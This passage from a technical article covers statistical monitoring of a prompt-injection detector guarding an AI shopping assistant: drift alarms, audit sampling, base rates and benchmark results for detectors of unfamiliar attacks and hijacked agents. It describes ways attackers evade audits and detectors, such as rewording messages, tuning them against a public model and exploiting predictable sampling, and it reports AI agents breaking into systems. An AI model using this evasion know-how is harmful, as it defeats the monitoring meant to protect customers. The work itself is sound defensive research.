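Each day's multiplier is the probability of x confirmed misses at a rate of 3 a day, divided by the probability at 1 a day. A day with no misses multiplies the running product by 0.14, and a day with four multiplies it by 11. While the true rate is 1 a day, the multiplier averages exactly 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If recall falls to 70% on the day the test begins, the product reaches 20 in about four days on average.

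Podkopaev and Ramdas built a more general test that needs no assumption about how errors are distributed. It compares a model's error rate on a labelled reference set with its error rate on labelled data from live use. The operator raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a tolerance, chosen so that small losses are ignored. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously. In one experiment, they trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in errors on distorted ones. The only distortion that consistently caused an alarm was moving the digits within the image, which was arguably the mildest to a human eye.

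Attacks on the marketplace are much rarer than errors on distorted digits, so general-purpose bounds are a problem. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that uses only the fact that each error counts as 0 or 1, would require about 37 million audited messages, or ten years of samples, to distinguish 1 missed attack in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the observed variance are much tighter. A rare-event application needs one of those bounds or an explicit Poisson model.

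A long good record can also delay an alarm. When the error rate may change over time, the Podkopaev and Ramdas test tracks the average rate since monitoring began. If the marketplace has 100 normal days with 1 miss each and then 3 misses a day, the average doesn't pass 2 for another 100 days. The product test has the same weakness. After 100 normal days, the product is so small that it takes about 70 bad days to recover.

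The solution is to discard old evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method that starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the lifetime guarantee but keeps a minimum average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another such method, whose expected delay is shorter when the rise in errors is larger. The CUSUM resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, which erases the evidence built up on good days. With k = 1.82, it is the logarithm of the product test, rescaled and kept from falling below its starting value.

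Machine labels can help sequential tests raise an alarm sooner. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added prediction-powered inference to the Podkopaev and Ramdas test, using one true label and 15 model-made labels at each step. They monitored a question-answering model and gave it harder questions from step 200. Its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The test raised an alarm at about step 530 with true labels alone. Adding model-made labels brought the alarm forward, on average, to step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with GPT-4.1. But the monitored model made many errors in this test. For rare attacks, prediction-powered inference improves the marketplace's estimates only slightly, so adjudicating the flags is a much better way to speed up detection.

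### Spending a small label budget

An operator with few human labels can spread them evenly over time or save them for moments when something looks wrong. *MLDemon* (Ginart et al., 2021) proves that evenly spaced labelling achieves the best possible rate in the worst case, while labelling only when an anomaly detector fires can fail completely.

A visible change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. If the policy changes but the incoming messages don't, for example, an anomaly detector raises no alarm, so nobody labels anything and the specialist keeps passing messages that the new policy forbids. Labelling on demand saves money when the detector's signals are informative, so MLDemon uses unlabelled data to decide when to buy labels, but doesn't rely on that data alone.

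*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources in a similar way. Its system uses unlabelled signals to estimate what kind of drift is likely, then requests a few recent labels and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate that remains valid however often it is checked. It uses that limit to choose an intervention. On two image benchmarks and an artificial data stream, the system almost never exceeded the permitted error rate, and it outperformed both retraining on a fixed schedule and monitoring that only raises an alarm.

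A sensible policy for the marketplace is to keep sampling 1% of messages every day and hold some verifier calls in reserve for confirmation. When the CUSUM approaches its limit, the marketplace can audit another 9% of the previous day's messages from storage. The enlarged sample contains about 10 missed attacks if nothing has changed and about 30 if recall has fallen to 70%. An alarm threshold of 16 missed attacks gives a false alarm rate of 5% and detects the fall 99.8% of the time. The extra audit takes as many verifier calls as nine ordinary days, and people have to adjudicate 110 to 130 flags, but the answer can come within hours.

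### Finding the cause of a rise

An alarm shows that a count has risen, and the marketplace still has to find out why. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does most of the detecting, while people still do much of the investigating. In the running example, three quite different changes each raise the daily flags from 11 to 13:

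| Change | Attacks blocked per day | Attacks missed per day | Flags in the sample | Confirmed misses in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 11 | 1 |
| Recall falls to 70% | 700 | 300 | 13 | 3 |
| Attacks triple | 2,700 | 300 | 13 | 3 |
| Verifier's false positive rate rises to 0.12% | 900 | 100 | 13 | 1 |

#### A worse specialist or more attacks

Even with three days of data, the marketplace can use the number of blocked messages to tell a fall in recall from a rise in attacks. The specialist blocks 700 attacks a day if recall has fallen, and 2,700 if attacks have tripled. The marketplace can count these almost exactly, which makes up for the uncertainty about the misses. Nine confirmed misses in three days imply 300 a day, give or take about 200. Recall is then between 58% and 87% if the specialist blocks 700 attacks a day, and between 84% and 96% if it blocks 2,700.

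The two problems also call for different responses. If recall has fallen, the marketplace should read the confirmed misses, look for shared wording and retrain the specialist. If attacks have tripled, retraining may not help, because the specialist still catches the same share of them. But customers face three times as many successful attacks, so the marketplace might block the accounts responsible or limit what the assistant can do without approval.

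The marketplace can build this distinction into the alarm. At 90% recall, the specialist misses one attack for every nine it blocks, so the expected number of confirmed misses in a 1% sample is 0.01 × B/9, where B is the day's count of blocked attacks. When attacks triple, the expected count and the actual average both rise to 3, so the alarm doesn't go off. When recall falls to 70%, the expected count drops to 0.78 while the actual average rises to 3, so the alarm goes off slightly sooner.

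#### A changed verifier

The verifier may have changed instead, because the vendor updated the model or someone at the marketplace edited its prompt. Adjudication removes any extra false alarms this causes from the count of misses, but an operator who tracks raw flags would wrongly conclude that the specialist had got worse.

Re-running the verifier on old messages separates a change in the verifier from a change in the messages, because the messages stay the same. Suppose the marketplace has stored 100,000 messages from before the rise, of which the verifier flagged 110 at the time. If the current verifier flags 130, its false positive rate has risen. Staff need to read only the messages whose verdict changed. A gold set with 1,000 harmless messages would be too small, since a rise of 0.02 percentage points would add only 0.2 flags on average.

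Gold sets are more useful for checking the verifier's recall. If it used to catch 190 of 200 known attacks and now catches 160, the drop is clear. Such a drop can hide drift. Suppose the specialist's misses double to 200 a day just as the verifier starts to overlook half of the attacks in the sample. The marketplace still confirms 1 miss a day, so its chart stays flat. To guard against this, the gold set should include confirmed misses from earlier samples.

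Dobi and colleagues pin model versions where possible, so that a vendor can't change the verifier unannounced. When an alert fires, they relabel the same sampled items and send the positives that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real. If the written policy has changed, old samples also need relabeling under the new definition, or the series will show a jump on the day of the change.

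If adjudicators reject more flags than before but the verifier still gives the same answers on old messages, the harmless traffic has probably changed. Grouping the rejected flags by language, country or attachment type may show which part changed. Husain (2024), in *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, describes a method that doesn't require choosing the groups in advance, in which the operator trains a simple classifier to tell messages from two periods apart. If it succeeds, the features it relies on show what changed. Husain's demonstration uncovered an accidental edit to a prompt template. The classifier can miss changes that its features don't capture.

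### Alarms that need no labels

The specialist scores every message, so an operator can also monitor the scores for drift. Leong does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of recent scores and that of a reference period. Leong sets the alarm threshold using simulated streams with no shift. Because the test uses a moving window, it has no guarantee against false alarms over an unlimited period.

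The method is attractive because it is fast. Leong's smaller window holds 100 scores, which the marketplace would collect in about nine seconds, and no verifier or adjudicator has to read anything. The method could quickly reveal a broken input pipeline or a sudden change in the kind of message arriving.

The test is much less suited to rare attacks. Even if the marketplace compared two full days of scores, random variation alone would produce a gap of about 0.0019 or more one time in twenty. Attacks make up 0.1% of messages, so even if every attack moved from the highest score to the lowest, the gap would be only 0.001. The fall in recall from 90% to 70% would contribute about 0.0002, which is too little for the test to detect. By contrast, if the marketplace opened in Portugal and 2% of its messages were now harmless ones in Portuguese with unusual scores, the gap could reach 0.02 and set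 off an alarm at once.

Looking only at the high scores works better. The number of blocked messages normally varies by about 30 a day, so a drop from 900 to 700 would stand out within a day, sooner than in the audit sample. But this count can't establish recall. It would also fall to 700 if recall stayed at 90% and attacks fell to 778 a day, and it wouldn't change if there were 200 extra attacks a day of a kind that the specialist passes.

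Labels don't help much either if the test is designed to detect any change, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined a method that uses true labels to detect departures from a stable distribution. Its output looked similar whether a slow drift barely affected accuracy or seriously reduced it. It reliably detected only sharp changes, and its evidence for a shift can fade as the new conditions become normal.

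Statistical methods that estimate accuracy without labels must assume that the model's probabilities are trustworthy, or something similar, and drift can break that assumption. In an image-recognition experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. A test that used both true and model-made labels raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

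## The statistics of rare new attacks

Drift alarms respond to a rise in the number of missed attacks, and a new attack may involve too few requests to cause such a rise. Suppose someone sends the marketplace 50 injections of a new kind in a day and the specialist passes them all. The audit sample will contain an average of 0.5 of these injections, so the chart of confirmed misses will hardly move, and the marketplace will probably have at most one example from which to notice the attack.

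### The chance of drawing at least one

Let r be the sampling rate and n the number of attack requests that the specialist passes. Each request stays out of the sample with probability 1 − r. With independent draws, all n stay out with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

The verifier must also recognise the attack. If its recall is s, each request has a chance of r × s of both entering the sample and raising a flag, and the formula becomes

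P = 1 − (1 − rs)^n

At a sampling rate of 1%, this gives:

| Attack requests | Verifier catches all | Verifier catches 80% | Verifier catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 33% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 55% | 39% |
| 299 | 95% | 91% | 78% |

A perfect verifier needs 299 requests for a 95% chance. One that catches 80% needs 373, and one that catches half needs 598.

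Veterinary inspectors do similar calculations when they test part of a shipment for disease. They usually draw a fixed number of animals, which calls for a slightly different formula. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives a version that allows for an imperfect test, with an example of 100 salamanders, 3 of them infected. A random sample of 10 has a 27.3% chance of including an infected one, compared with 27.1% under the simpler formula above. For a sample of 10,000 from a million, the difference between the formulas is negligible.

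The second formula assumes that the verifier's chance of detecting an attack is independent for each request, which is a more doubtful assumption. If the 50 requests are copies of one message, the verifier will probably detect all of them or none. Suppose it always detects half of all new kinds of attack and never detects the rest. A campaign of 299 requests then has a 48% chance of discovery instead of 78%, and no campaign, however large, has more than a 50% chance.

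### Catching an attack after it has worked

Kisielewicz and colleagues distinguish a fast model that screens a request before it reaches the application from one that checks a copy of the traffic and finds attacks only afterwards. The marketplace's specialist is the first kind. Its audit is the second, so it can detect attacks but not prevent them. The marketplace could hold sampled messages until the verifier finishes, but that would stop only the 1% of attacks in the sample.

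An audit can still cut a campaign short. At a 1% sampling rate, the first request to be sampled is on average the hundredth. If an attacker sends 1,000 requests at 50 an hour, the hundredth arrives about two hours after the start. An operator that verifies and adjudicates it within minutes can stop most of the remaining 900. If staff don't read the flag until 18 hours later, the attacker will have sent all 1,000.

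A late discovery still has some value, because the marketplace can search its stored messages for similar wording, reverse refunds, warn customers whose addresses leaked and retrain the specialist. Some attacks also last a long time. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite a finding by Bilge and Dumitraş that attacks on undisclosed software flaws lasted 312 days on average, and that disclosure could multiply attacks on a flaw by up to 100,000. An attacker who sent the marketplace one request a day for 312 days would have a 96% chance of appearing in the sample. Discovery would take 100 days on average, but it might come before other attackers learned the method.

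### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the marketplace finds no attack of a given kind among 10,000 audited messages. If a share p of passed messages were of that kind, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For a sample of n messages, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* derives this formula for side effects that no patient in a small trial has experienced.

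Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For the marketplace, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03% of traffic, so a clean day's sample is compatible with up to 300 successful attacks of a new kind that day.

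Auditing for longer without finding an attack lowers the daily limit on missed attacks but not the limit on the total. After a month of 300,000 audits that find no attacks, the limit is 10 a day, or 300 over the month. At a 1% sampling rate, a clean record of any length is compatible with about 300 attacks in total, or 375 if the verifier catches 80% of the attacks it checks. Only a higher sampling rate or a better verifier reduces that number.

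The limit is also a poor estimate of how many attacks there are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits out of caution can backfire when they are used in later calculations, and that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. For example, if the marketplace starts by treating every possible attack rate as equally likely, it would expect 100 attacks a day after a clean sample of 10,000. If it starts with the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, it would expect 50. An operator with records of how often new kinds of attack have appeared would do better to start from those.

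### One real attack among ten false alarms

Even if an attack enters the sample and the verifier flags it, a person still has to notice it. In the running example, the verifier flags about 11 messages a day, of which 10 are harmless.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the classic argument about this problem. Consider a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in 10 records. The share of records that belong to an intrusion is 2 in 100,000. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

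P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I)P(A | I) / [P(I)P(A | I) + P(not I)P(A | not I)]

Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, because it depends mostly on the false positive rate. If the system raises 100 false alarms a day and also detects the two intrusions, about 2% of its alarms are real.

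Axelsson was concerned with how people respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. They may then ignore alarms even when there are few enough to investigate. Eleven flags take a few minutes to read, so keeping people's attention is a bigger problem for the marketplace than finding the time.

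New attacks are even rarer among the flags. The verifier flags about 330 messages a month, and a campaign of 50 requests adds half a flag on average, so the chance that any given flag belongs to the campaign is about 1 in 660. Adjudicators who record only "attack" or "harmless" would group a flag from the campaign with the month's 30 ordinary misses, so they also need to note whether they have seen the method before.

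A larger random sample doesn't improve these proportions. If the marketplace sampled 10% of messages, it would have about 10 missed attacks among 110 flags. Following up each flag would give it better evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the base-rate problem at the level of users and proposes policies that wait before acting on a signal. While waiting, the marketplace could send the flagged account's other messages to the verifier. If each of the 11 accounts had 50 other messages, this would take 550 extra verifier calls, about 5% of the daily audit. About one in 20 harmless accounts would produce another flag, while an account used for the whole campaign would produce dozens. The method is less reliable when false alarms cluster, as they might for a customer who sells books on computer security.

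### Sampling where the specialist is suspicious

One way to find more attacks with the same number of audits is to sample more heavily from messages the specialist scored highly. Disease surveillance has a similar practice, *risk-based sampling*, in which inspectors test the likelier cases first. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes it as a way to take advantage of differences in risk. Unlike infected animals, however, attackers can adapt to avoid detection by writing messages that get low scores.

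As before, suppose that 20 of the day's 100 missed attacks scored just below the blocking threshold and the specialist passed the other 80 with confidence. Let the 20 near misses lie among the 10,000 highest-scoring passed messages. The marketplace can spend its 10,000 audits in different ways, and the last column gives the chance of sampling a new campaign of 50 requests that the specialist passes with confidence:

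| Use of 10,000 audits | Near misses found per day | Confident misses found per day | Chance of sampling the new campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.2 | 0.8 | 39% |
| All on the highest scores | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Half on the highest scores, half on the rest | 10 | 0.4 | 22% |

Sampling by score finds many more near misses, which are useful for retraining and for choosing a threshold, and content platforms have reported gains from it. But it reduces the chance of finding an attack that the specialist confidently passes. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that specialists can confidently pass much of an unfamiliar attack family.

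Sampling messages in proportion to their scores has the same defect in a milder form. If passed messages have an average score of 0.01 and the new attack scores 0.001, each attack request has a tenth of the average chance of selection. The probability of sampling at least one request from a campaign of 50 falls from 39% to 5%.

Every passed message therefore needs a minimum chance of selection, whatever its score. If that minimum is 0.5% and an attacker sends 50 requests, the chance of sampling at least one is at least 22%, however well the attacker disguises them. The same sample can still be used to estimate the specialist's recall, with no sampled message counting as more than 200 messages.

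### Signals that do not come from the specialist

The marketplace can also direct its audits with a signal that doesn't depend on the specialist's output. Suppose the signal marks 1% of passed messages, and the marketplace uses half its audits to check every second marked message and the other half to sample the rest. If the signal marks only one in ten of a new campaign's requests, the chance of sampling at least one of 50 requests from that campaign rises from 39% to 94%.

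That result depends on the requests varying enough for the signal to mark some and miss others. If they are all copies of one message, the signal marks all of them or none. If it has a one-in-ten chance of marking them all, the overall chance is 30%, which is worse than with a flat sample. For copied messages, the signal must mark more than about 22% of new kinds of attack to be worth using.

#### Unusual messages

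One possible signal is how unusual a message is. Axelsson describes this approach, *anomaly detection*, as treating everything unusual as suspect. It needs no example of the attack, so it could detect attacks that are new to the system. Detectors based on known patterns are fast and efficient but have difficulty with unknown attacks. Some early researchers proposed combining the two approaches.

Unusual messages are often harmless, such as the first ones from Portugal when the marketplace opens there. An attack can also look ordinary if it adds just one line to a familiar complaint about a parcel. If the system continuously learns what is normal, an attacker can train it to accept an attack by introducing the attack gradually, a weakness Axelsson notes.

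#### A second cheap model

The marketplace could run another small model on all traffic and audit the messages it flags at a higher rate. The two models should differ in training data or method, since models that learned from the same examples are likely to miss the same attacks. Hand-written rules are one option, and Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a cascade that began with a public set of rules for web attacks.

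If the second model costs as much as the specialist, the average cost per request rises from 1.5 units to 2.5. The same money would pay for a 3% random sample, which has a 78% chance of including at least one request from a campaign of 50. To match that chance while marking only 1% of all passed traffic, the second model must mark about 5% of the campaign's requests if they are varied, or about 72% of new kinds of attack if the requests in each campaign are copies. A rule set that costs almost nothing to run has a much lower standard to meet.

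#### Accounts and similar messages

Grouping messages by account can help when the marketplace reads a whole account in response to a flag, but it can hurt when the marketplace uses accounts to draw the sample. If it picked 1% of accounts at random and read everything they sent, an attacker who sent all 50 requests from one account would have only a 1% chance of being discovered, compared with 39% when it samples messages individually.

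Grouping messages by similarity is more promising. If 50 passed messages are nearly identical, the marketplace can learn about all 50 by sending one to the verifier. Ordinary customers also send near-identical messages, but staff need to clear each common wording only once.

An attacker can defeat this by rewording every message and using many accounts. Attackers already do something similar with malicious software. Threat analysts increasingly see them build bespoke software for each target, which makes it harder to recognise attackers by their tools or to track families of malware (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

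### Extrapolating from the riskiest sampled requests

A sample contains some information about events more extreme than any in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to predict failures that a small test of a language model would miss. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the share of repeated submissions that would produce a given unwanted behaviour. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour on one attempt may still produce it once in a thousand, so these probabilities show how close the model came to failing even when a test records no failures.

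Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same factor. They estimated this factor by fitting a straight line to −log(−log Q(n)) against log n for the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

The marketplace could apply the method by replaying its 10,000 audited messages many times in a test copy of the assistant. Suppose the riskiest message diverts the assistant in 1% of attempts and the tenth riskiest in 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q is 3 at one message in 1,000 and 2 at one in 10,000, so the factor is two thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives 1.33 at one in 100,000 and 0.89 at one in a million, or success rates of 4.6% and 13%. The riskiest message in a full day's traffic of a million is therefore forecast to divert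 the assistant about 13% of the time. Replaying every message thousands of times would be expensive, but Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on messages that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

In their main experiments, they generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give false reassurance. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to the whole sample.

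The method assumes that the sampled queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues generated both sets in the same way, and say they did not study attackers who adapt. A new kind of attack breaks the assumption. Suppose someone sends 50 messages tomorrow, using a new kind of attack that works 90% of the time. Today's sample can't contain any of them, so the forecast stays at 13%. Even tomorrow's sample has a 61% chance of containing none. The extrapolation is useful for predicting how bad the worst example of a familiar attack will be, and it could be a good early warning as traffic grows, but it gives no information about kinds of attack missing from the sample.

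### Keeping the selection unpredictable

An attacker who knows which messages the marketplace will audit can send the attack in the others. Auditing every hundredth message, or only messages from new accounts, lets such an attacker avoid the audit. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector can't check everything and the other player decides whether and where to break the rules. The inspector usually does best by choosing what to check at random, with probabilities that leave the other player no safe way to break the rules.

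Score-weighted selection is partly predictable if the specialist is a public model. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that anyone can query a hosted model and tune an attack against it, whereas a detector trained on an operator's own traffic stays private. An attacker could therefore look for wording that gets a low score, which would also make an audit less likely. The minimum selection probability limits the attacker's gain if the random draw stays secret.

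Random checks can also deter attacks, but at a 1% rate the effect is weak. Suppose a fraction r of requests is checked, and the verifier catches an attack it checks with probability s. If an attacker gains g from an unnoticed request and loses l when caught, sending it is worthwhile as long as (1 − rs)g is greater than rs × l. Even with a perfect verifier, the loss must exceed 99 times the gain to deter the attacker, and losing an account that took two minutes to create is a much smaller loss than that.

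### A weaker check on everything or a stronger check on a sample

Some practitioners would replace sampling with a modest second check on every item, as *Our Own Jev* recommends for small in-house judges. In the running example, the audit costs half a unit per request, which would instead pay for a second check on every passed message if that check cost half as much as the specialist.

There is a strong argument for the broad check where one successful attack could do serious damage. If the check recognises 20% of new attack requests, it has a 20% chance of stopping any given one before the assistant reads it. The audit has a 1% chance of sampling that request, and usually does so too late to stop it.

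One argument for sampling is that it raises fewer false alarms. If both approaches had a false positive rate of 0.1%, checking every message would flag about 1,000 harmless messages a day instead of 10, and would delay or block the customers who sent them. Another argument is that a cheap model is likely to miss every copy of an attack it doesn't recognise, so the attacker can repeat a successful message indefinitely. Random sampling gives the better model another chance to catch the attack each time it is repeated.

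The cheap, broad check is the better defence against isolated attacks, and sampling becomes more valuable as campaigns grow. Suppose the cheap check recognises either all or none of the requests in a new kind of attack. To match the sample's chance of catching the attack, it then has to recognise 1% of new kinds if the campaign is a single request, 39% if it is 50 requests and 95% if it is 299.

### Attacks that are faster but not new

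The value of sampling to find new attacks also depends on how often attackers use new methods. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software designed for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, and the software could learn immediately from failed attempts.

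These attacks were break-ins to computer systems, so the finding applies to prompt injection only by analogy. If the marketplace faced the same pattern, the audit would be most useful for measuring how well the specialist handles familiar attacks that arrive in larger numbers and slightly altered forms. Thorough attackers would also be easier to find. The NCSC described the activity as noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that later tools might be stealthier. If an automated attacker got 1,000 variants past the specialist, a 1% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

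A fast attack can finish before an audit detects it. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent found and exploited a known type of database flaw within 90 minutes of receiving rudimentary instructions. If an attacker sent the marketplace 1,000 successful requests in that time, the first sampled request would arrive after about nine minutes on average. A verifier that works continuously could then help stop the rest, but an overnight audit would be too late to stop any of them.

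The finding may understate novelty, for the same reason that labelling only suspicious items overstates recall. The NCSC was describing incidents that organisations had noticed and reported, and a new, quiet attack is less likely to be among them. The NCSC also quickly revised its assessment of what AI can do, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on December 1. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the post followed a test in which two AI models broke into the hardest practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. Attackers with such models would depend less on known weaknesses than the attackers the NCSC saw in the autumn.

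## Experiments on specialists facing unfamiliar attacks

The calculations so far assume that the specialist passes every request in a new campaign. A real specialist may detect some of them, or at least score them high enough to escalate. Researchers estimate how many it would catch by training a detector on some kinds of attack and testing it on others.

### Seven families of web attack

The most direct test of escalation, by Kisielewicz and colleagues in November 2026, used seven families of attacks on websites rather than prompt injections. A web request carries values such as a search term or a file name, and an attacker replaces one of them with something harmful. In *path traversal*, for example, the value is a file path that leads outside the folder visitors are allowed to read. The other six families include SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query, and Log4Shell,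 which exploits a flaw in a popular logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021.

The harmless traffic came from recordings of people using 692 real websites, and the researchers inserted each attack into one of the recorded requests. In the original benchmark, every attack arrived in the same bare request, so a classifier that never read the attack text could separate attacks from harmless traffic perfectly. After the insertion, the same classifier did no better than chance.

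The researchers then removed one family at a time from all the data an operator would use to train the model, recalibrate its raw scores into probabilities, and set the escalation threshold. They set each threshold so that the model escalated 5% of harmless requests, then measured how much of the removed family scored above it.

One of the specialists was ModernBERT, a language model with 149 million parameters that operators can train as a classifier. The researchers trained it ten times on identical data that contained no path traversal attacks, so the runs differed only in their random seeds and in small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. Across the runs, it gave 37% to 60% of the traversal attacks a probability below 0.05 and escalated 50% to 81% of them. When the training data included traversal attacks, it escalated 99.8% of the same requests.

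All ten runs escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the families in their training data, so an operator who tested only on those families could not have told the best run from the worst. Seven runs trained without Log4Shell varied as much, escalating between 60% and 96% of Log4Shell attacks. A simpler specialist that uses only short character sequences did far worse on traversal, where its escalation rate fell from 97% to 2%.

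The loss depends heavily on the attack family. ModernBERT escalated 98% each of cross-site scripting and command execution attacks when it had never trained on them, about as much as Jev. Only three of the seven families were large enough for firm estimates, which is too few to predict the result for another family.

Recalibration explains much of the misplaced confidence. Among the known families, a middling score nearly always means a harmless request, so recalibration converts it to a low probability. Many traversal attacks got middling scores, so their probabilities were tiny even though they ranked above most harmless requests. In three of the runs, the 5% budget put the threshold at a probability of only 0.02 to 0.03, so the budget rule escalated some attacks that a fixed cut-off of 0.05 would have passed. Escalating the top few per cent of scores therefore protects an operator somewhat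 better than relying on the probabilities.

Several fixes helped only a little. Averaging the ten runs raised escalation to 75%, but the average still gave 38% of traversal attacks a probability below 0.05. Adding a measure of how far a request lies from the training data raised the best run's escalation from 81% to 87%. None of three pairs of models escalated significantly more attacks than its better member alone. This is weak evidence against running a second cheap model, because two of the pairs included Jev, which left little room for improvement.

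### General decision models on the same attacks

Jev and Clef, which need no training by the operator, escalated at least 97.6% of every family within the 5% budget. For the marketplace, a 5% budget would mean sending about 50,000 harmless requests a day to the verifier. At a budget of 0.1%, or about 1,000 a day, Jev still escalated 82% to 97% of each family, and Clef escalated 68% to 91%. The best ModernBERT run escalated 6% of traversal at that budget.

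These figures may overstate how well Jev and Clef handle unfamiliar attacks. The attack collections have been public for years and neither vendor fully documents its training data, so the models may have been trained on a family that was removed from the operator's data. The result therefore applies to operators whose own data lack a family, which is common, but it doesn't show how the models would handle an attack that nobody had seen before.

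The researchers looked for newer attacks and found very few. Jev escalated all nine exploits published after its release, and Clef escalated four of the five published after its own. Nine out of nine is compatible with a true escalation rate as low as 66%. All nine exploits also belong to familiar classes of attack.

Results were similar on a larger set of 423 exploits for flaws from 2025 and 2026. Jev escalated 98%, Clef 97% and ModernBERT 68%. But the exploits came from a security scanner, whose requests look different from ordinary browsing even without the attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues took 62 of the requests and replaced the attack with an ordinary value, such as a user name. Jev escalated 37% of these harmless look-alikes and Clef 27%. But Jev scored every exploit higher than its look-alike, so it was responding to the attack as well as to the request's shape. After training on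 older exploits, ModernBERT escalated 99% of the recent ones but also 89% of the look-alikes, so the 99% alone would overstate how well it distinguished attacks from harmless requests.

The kind of harmless traffic matters just as much. On an older research collection with artificial harmless requests, Jev gave 92% of the harmless ones a probability above 0.5 of being an attack. To escalate no more than 5% of them, the threshold had to rise so far that Jev escalated only 10% of LDAP injections, which are attacks on staff and user directories, and Clef only 15%. ModernBERT escalated all of them without having trained on that family, probably because attacks in most families of that collection share a telltale run of encoded spaces. Neither ranking of the models can be assumed to hold for a service with different customers.

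Putting a lightweight filter in front of a good specialist can also make the system miss unfamiliar attacks again. When the character-sequence model selected the 20% of traffic passed to Jev, the combination escalated 19% of traversal attacks, compared with 99% for Jev alone.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

The marketplace could also watch what its assistant does after reading a message. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that check the finished record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an injection succeeded. The tests used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial records, and AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of real models.

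A common measure of such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. One detector, a logistic regression on the tools an agent called and its general behaviour, had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it caught 77% of hijacks and flagged 19% of other sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. At the marketplace's base rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% would be real.

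The share of alerts that were real also depended on the type of harmless session. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if all of them resembled attacks. In eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Next, the researchers hid the names of more and more tools to simulate an agent that had received new ones since training. The AUROC of a network that reads the sequence of tool names fell from 0.936 to 0.674. A simpler detector that ignores tool names stayed at 0.830, and had overtaken the network by the time about half of the tool calls involved a hidden name. Training had never adjusted the network's input for an unknown tool. At an unchanged threshold, the network flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions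 when no tool names were hidden and 74% when all were. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed the problem.

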